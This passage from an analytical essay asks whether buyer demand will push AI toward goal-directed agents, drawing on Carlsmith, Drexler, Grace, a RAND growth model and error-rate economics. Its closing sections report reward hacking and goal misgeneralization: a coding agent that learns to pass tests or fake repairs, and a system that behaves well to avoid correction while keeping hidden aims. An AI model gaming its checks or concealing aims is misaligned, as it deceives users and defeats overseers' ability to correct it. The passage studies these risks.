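- Its model is good enough to work out what would follow if it gained more computing power, or if people tried to switch it off. Carlsmith calls this strategic awareness.

Carlsmith gave this premise 80 percent, mainly because planning seems very useful. Creating and selling a profitable product, for example, means choosing actions by predicting their results. But he also counted cases where planning systems are the cheapest to build, or where planning is a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. He wrote that if people pay for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. The 80 percent is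 therefore not an estimate of what buyers want. It is also not a forecast of whether systems will be given authority to carry out actions, because a system that only answers questions can be a planner in Carlsmith's sense.

The remaining 20 percent came mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the work without planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith noted that people had often wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do a task.

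The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought 20 percent was too much doubt, and compared planning systems to motor cars. In the early days of steam, no engine moved itself, because engines were too heavy and weak. A sceptic could have taken the lack of self-propelled machines as a clue that they would not matter much to the economy. Kokotajlo argued that, despite doubts much like Carlsmith's, people could reasonably have been more than 90 percent confident that cars would be useful if anyone could build them.

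One reader accused Kokotajlo of hindsight bias, arguing that people who grew up with cars cannot easily judge how obvious their usefulness was before they existed. The reader noted that other inventions that do something useful, such as quantum computers, may stay niche. The reader also argued that if Carlsmith was right to say 80 percent, doubts like Carlsmith's should turn out wrong about 80 percent of the time, so one example where they did proves little. Kokotajlo largely accepted this last point and said he had meant the analogy only to show that confidence above 90 percent could be reasonable.

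Sales since 2023 are better evidence than the analogy. Customers have paid tens of billions of dollars for language models, much of it for agents that plan towards a goal and revise the plan when a step fails. This justifies raising Carlsmith's figure as far as planning is concerned. Strategic awareness is more like the flammability of wood, because customers got it along with what they wanted, a model that programs well. Carlsmith observed that training on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system knows about its own situation.

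### Drexler's market of bounded services

Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, some of them agents. He argued that buyers want particular jobs done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that a separate system can do each one. He therefore saw little practical reason to build a single general agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. He still thought somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so.

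He also predicted which decisions people would hand over to AI. In missile guidance or financial trading, speed matters so much that competition favours letting software act. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader loses little by keeping the final say.

Under the break-even model, people also keep rare, high-stakes decisions, and Claude Code's users do keep most decisions about the purpose of the work. Drexler's forecast is less accurate about how companies build these products. He expected broad abilities to come from combining specialised components, but the best-selling agents rely on general language models that can write code, analyse data and draft letters. A customer can still limit such a model to a narrow service by restricting its tools and permissions, but changing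 those settings is much easier than adapting a specialised system to a different kind of work.

### Why buyers may stop short of full goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the tendency to find and take whatever actions bring about a given outcome, including in new situations. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that buyers will want a moderate amount of it.

Her argument starts with what a buyer gains from a goal-directed system. Without one, a person has to decide what would achieve the objective and ask the system for each piece of work. A goal-directed system does this strategic thinking too, but it can do so to different degrees. A better thermostat might control the windows as well as the heating. An extremely goal-directed one might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

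The more resourcefully a system pursues a goal that its buyer has specified badly, the more damage it can do. Some of this damage falls on the buyer, who therefore has a reason to stop adding goal-directedness once more would do them more harm than good. The rest falls on other people, and the buyer has less reason to care about it. Grace concludes that buyers will choose more goal-directedness than is best for society, but probably not a very high degree.

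In an invented example, a shop tells a system to increase its profits and can choose how freely the system pursues them. The amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

| How the system pursues profit | Gain from delegating | Damage to the shop | Damage to others | Net gain to the shop | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list of steps | 40 | 2 | 1 | 38 | 37 |
| Chooses among familiar methods | 70 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 55 |
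| Invents new methods within limits | 90 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Does anything that raises profit | 100 | 60 | 200 | 40 | −160 |

The shop does best with a system that invents methods within limits, but society would do better with one that sticks to familiar methods. Both lose with the most goal-directed system.

The agents now on sale mostly fit this pattern. Coding agents choose their own methods, but within limits such as those of Anthropic's auto mode. Recommender systems fit the part about other people, because a platform profits from the extra viewing while viewers bear much of any harm. Sales are only an indirect test, since they do not measure goal-directedness. A buyer who wants firm limits might still prefer the most resourceful agent that works within them.

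Grace also assumes that buyers can choose how goal-directed their systems are. She says she does not know what kind of system machine learning most naturally produces. If developers can make agents reliable only by rewarding results, customers may have to accept more goal-directedness than they want.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that Grace's objections either have answers already or disappear if one states the argument for AI risk slightly differently. They think economic pressure clearly favours systems that reliably achieve outcomes. That is probably right, but it is compatible with Grace's view of what buyers want, because a system that reliably does what its owner intended must also avoid side effects the owner would object to.

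### RAND's comparison of two economies

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) uses a growth model to estimate the economic case for agents, comparing an economy where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them. Over 1,000 simulations covering 2025 to 2045, the economy with autonomous AI grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. The median difference is lower, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. By 2045, the economy with autonomous AI is on average about 3.6 times as large as the other.

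Both economies produce output *Y* from capital *K*, technology *A* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

*L* is the number of human workers in the tool economy and the number of human workers plus AI agents in the agent economy, where each agent counts as one to ten people. Doubling *L* raises output by about 57 percent if nothing else changes. The tool economy would need more than a century to double *L*, because its workforce grows by only 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year. The agent economy can double *L* by buying computers, which become 15 percent cheaper each year until they reach a minimum price. Agents also do research, which speeds up the growth of *A*.

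The result follows largely from the model's assumptions. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because the model defines the tool economy as one whose growth is limited by the number of people. Tools in the model make researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive but do not directly help workers such as clerks or builders, which probably understates what tools can do. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that they substitute perfectly for people, and that the transition causes no disruption. Even so, the tool economy grew faster in about 2 percent of runs, where agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

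The model measures a gain to society, but no single buyer decides for society as a whole. A firm that lets an agent issue refunds saves a clerk's wages, but it does not capture the economy-wide benefit of faster research. In the simulations, the largest gains come only when agents make up over 90 percent of researchers, and replacing a quarter of human researchers brings little. A government that wants growth might have a reason to push for the larger shift even if individual firms did not.

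The same calculation can support caution. Sytsma estimates that safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP would justify staying with tools until 2045. Someone who thinks agents carry even a modest risk of catastrophe could consider that threshold easy to meet.

### A forecast from error rates and stakes

The break-even model applies to individual buyers. If a review costs $2 and catches 70 percent of mistakes, and the error rate is 2 percent, the review pays for itself only when a mistake costs more than $143. If errors halve every year, the error rate falls to 0.25 percent after three years, and the break-even cost of a mistake rises to about $1,140.

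How much work this frees from approval depends on how the stakes are distributed. The table assumes that only the error rate changes.

| Cost of a mistake | Decisions below the break-even stake now | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| $20 to $100, as with small refunds | All | All |
| $200 to $1,000, as with hotel bookings | None | All |
| Over $10,000, as with large payments to suppliers | None | None |
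| Spread evenly across powers of ten, from $1 to $1 million | 36% | 51% |

The same technical progress can therefore transform one business and leave another unchanged. The large payments would have to wait just over six years, or nearly 13 if a mistake cost $1 million. In the last row, agents would decide 51 percent of cases alone after three years, but those cases would contain only about 0.1 percent of the money at risk. The share of work that agents appeared to have taken over would depend on whether one counted decisions or money.

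The forecast also depends on the cost of review. If better tools halved that cost each year as well, the break-even stake would stay at $143 and no more work would be freed from review.

Buyers also need evidence that the error rate has fallen. Before a firm could stop requiring approval for payments where a mistake costs $10,000, it would have to show that the rate is below about 0.03 percent, which takes roughly 10,500 consecutive checks without an error. A firm that makes 1,000 such payments a year would need more than ten years, unless it could rely on other firms' records. Autonomy is therefore likely to lag behind improvements in the error rate where decisions are rare, but the delay is likely to be shorter where a seller can pool results from many customers.

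### Indicators to watch

Several measurements would help to distinguish between the forecasts:

- *Spending limits.* The largest payment that customers let an agent make alone is a direct sign of the break-even stake. If it rises in ordinary businesses as well as software companies, execution authority is spreading.
- *Users who restore approval.* If many experienced users turn auto mode off, the market claim deserves more credit.
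- *Errors found after delivery.* If errors fall for several years and approval stays as common as before, something other than reliability is holding buyers back, such as law, habit or preference.
- *Insurance exclusions.* If insurers stop excluding harm caused by AI, they have probably become more confident that they can price rare, widespread faults.
- *Differences between jurisdictions.* If AI prescribing grows in Utah and in states that copy its rules, but not elsewhere, law was the main obstacle.
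- *Long runs outside programming.* If customers accept the results of day-long unsupervised work in law or finance, demand for broad delegation extends beyond work that is easy to check.

None of these would reveal much about whether AI systems have goals of their own. To learn that, researchers need to test the systems themselves, for example by checking whether an agent keeps pursuing an aim after its user's instructions no longer call for it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling an agent's degree of agency directly, as a property separate from its intelligence. Such a measure would also allow a better test of Grace's argument, because researchers could use it to check whether customers prefer the less agentic of two equally capable products.

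### How own goals could arise without any demand

Training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The program came to treat collecting keys as a goal too, and in new settings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

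A related problem arises when developers do supply a goal, but not the one they had in mind. Developers rewarded one program for reducing the number of tomatoes in need of water that it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

A commercial agent could acquire an unwanted aim in the same way. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. If nearly every program that passes in training also works, the agent gets about the same reward whether it learns to write working programs or merely to pass tests. A customer with weaker tests may then receive code that passes them but does little else. The customer never asked for an agent that aims to pass tests for their own sake, but demand still contributed, because customers pay for agents that finish long tasks, and rewarding results is one of the main ways to train them.

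Drexler thinks AI systems are unlikely to develop more animal-like drives by default. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, he argues that evolution selected organisms for survival, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness, much as farmers breed domestic animals. He expects this to produce "responsive agency", which applies intelligence to assigned tasks. But he accepts that a system could still acquire goals through reinforcement learning, through design choices, or by imitating the people who wrote its training text, many of whom wanted power or feared death. He thinks developers can do something about these routes because they depend on how a system is built.

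An unwanted aim is also not enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but that the agent won't necessarily seek it by every available means. Money would help him achieve his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. He notes that many examples of misgeneralization involve very simple programs, while language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

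That answer shows that the model understood the instruction, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after long training that rewarded results. The agent in the coding example might explain why faking a repair is wrong and still fake one if training had rewarded it for passing tests.

Customers provide some protection, because an agent that fakes repairs is a bad product and its developer has a reason to fix it. But customers can reject only the behaviour they notice, and they have less reason to object when somebody else is harmed. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term aims of its own might behave well long after its release, because open misconduct would risk correction. Market pressure would do little to remove those aims, since the product would seem to work as advertised.

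In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that leading companies' growing focus on general-purpose agents is dangerous, and propose building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI instead, as a safer foundation. Such a system could sell well where customers mainly need answers, as in some scientific research, but it would probably need public money or legal restrictions on competing agents where customers want the work done for them.
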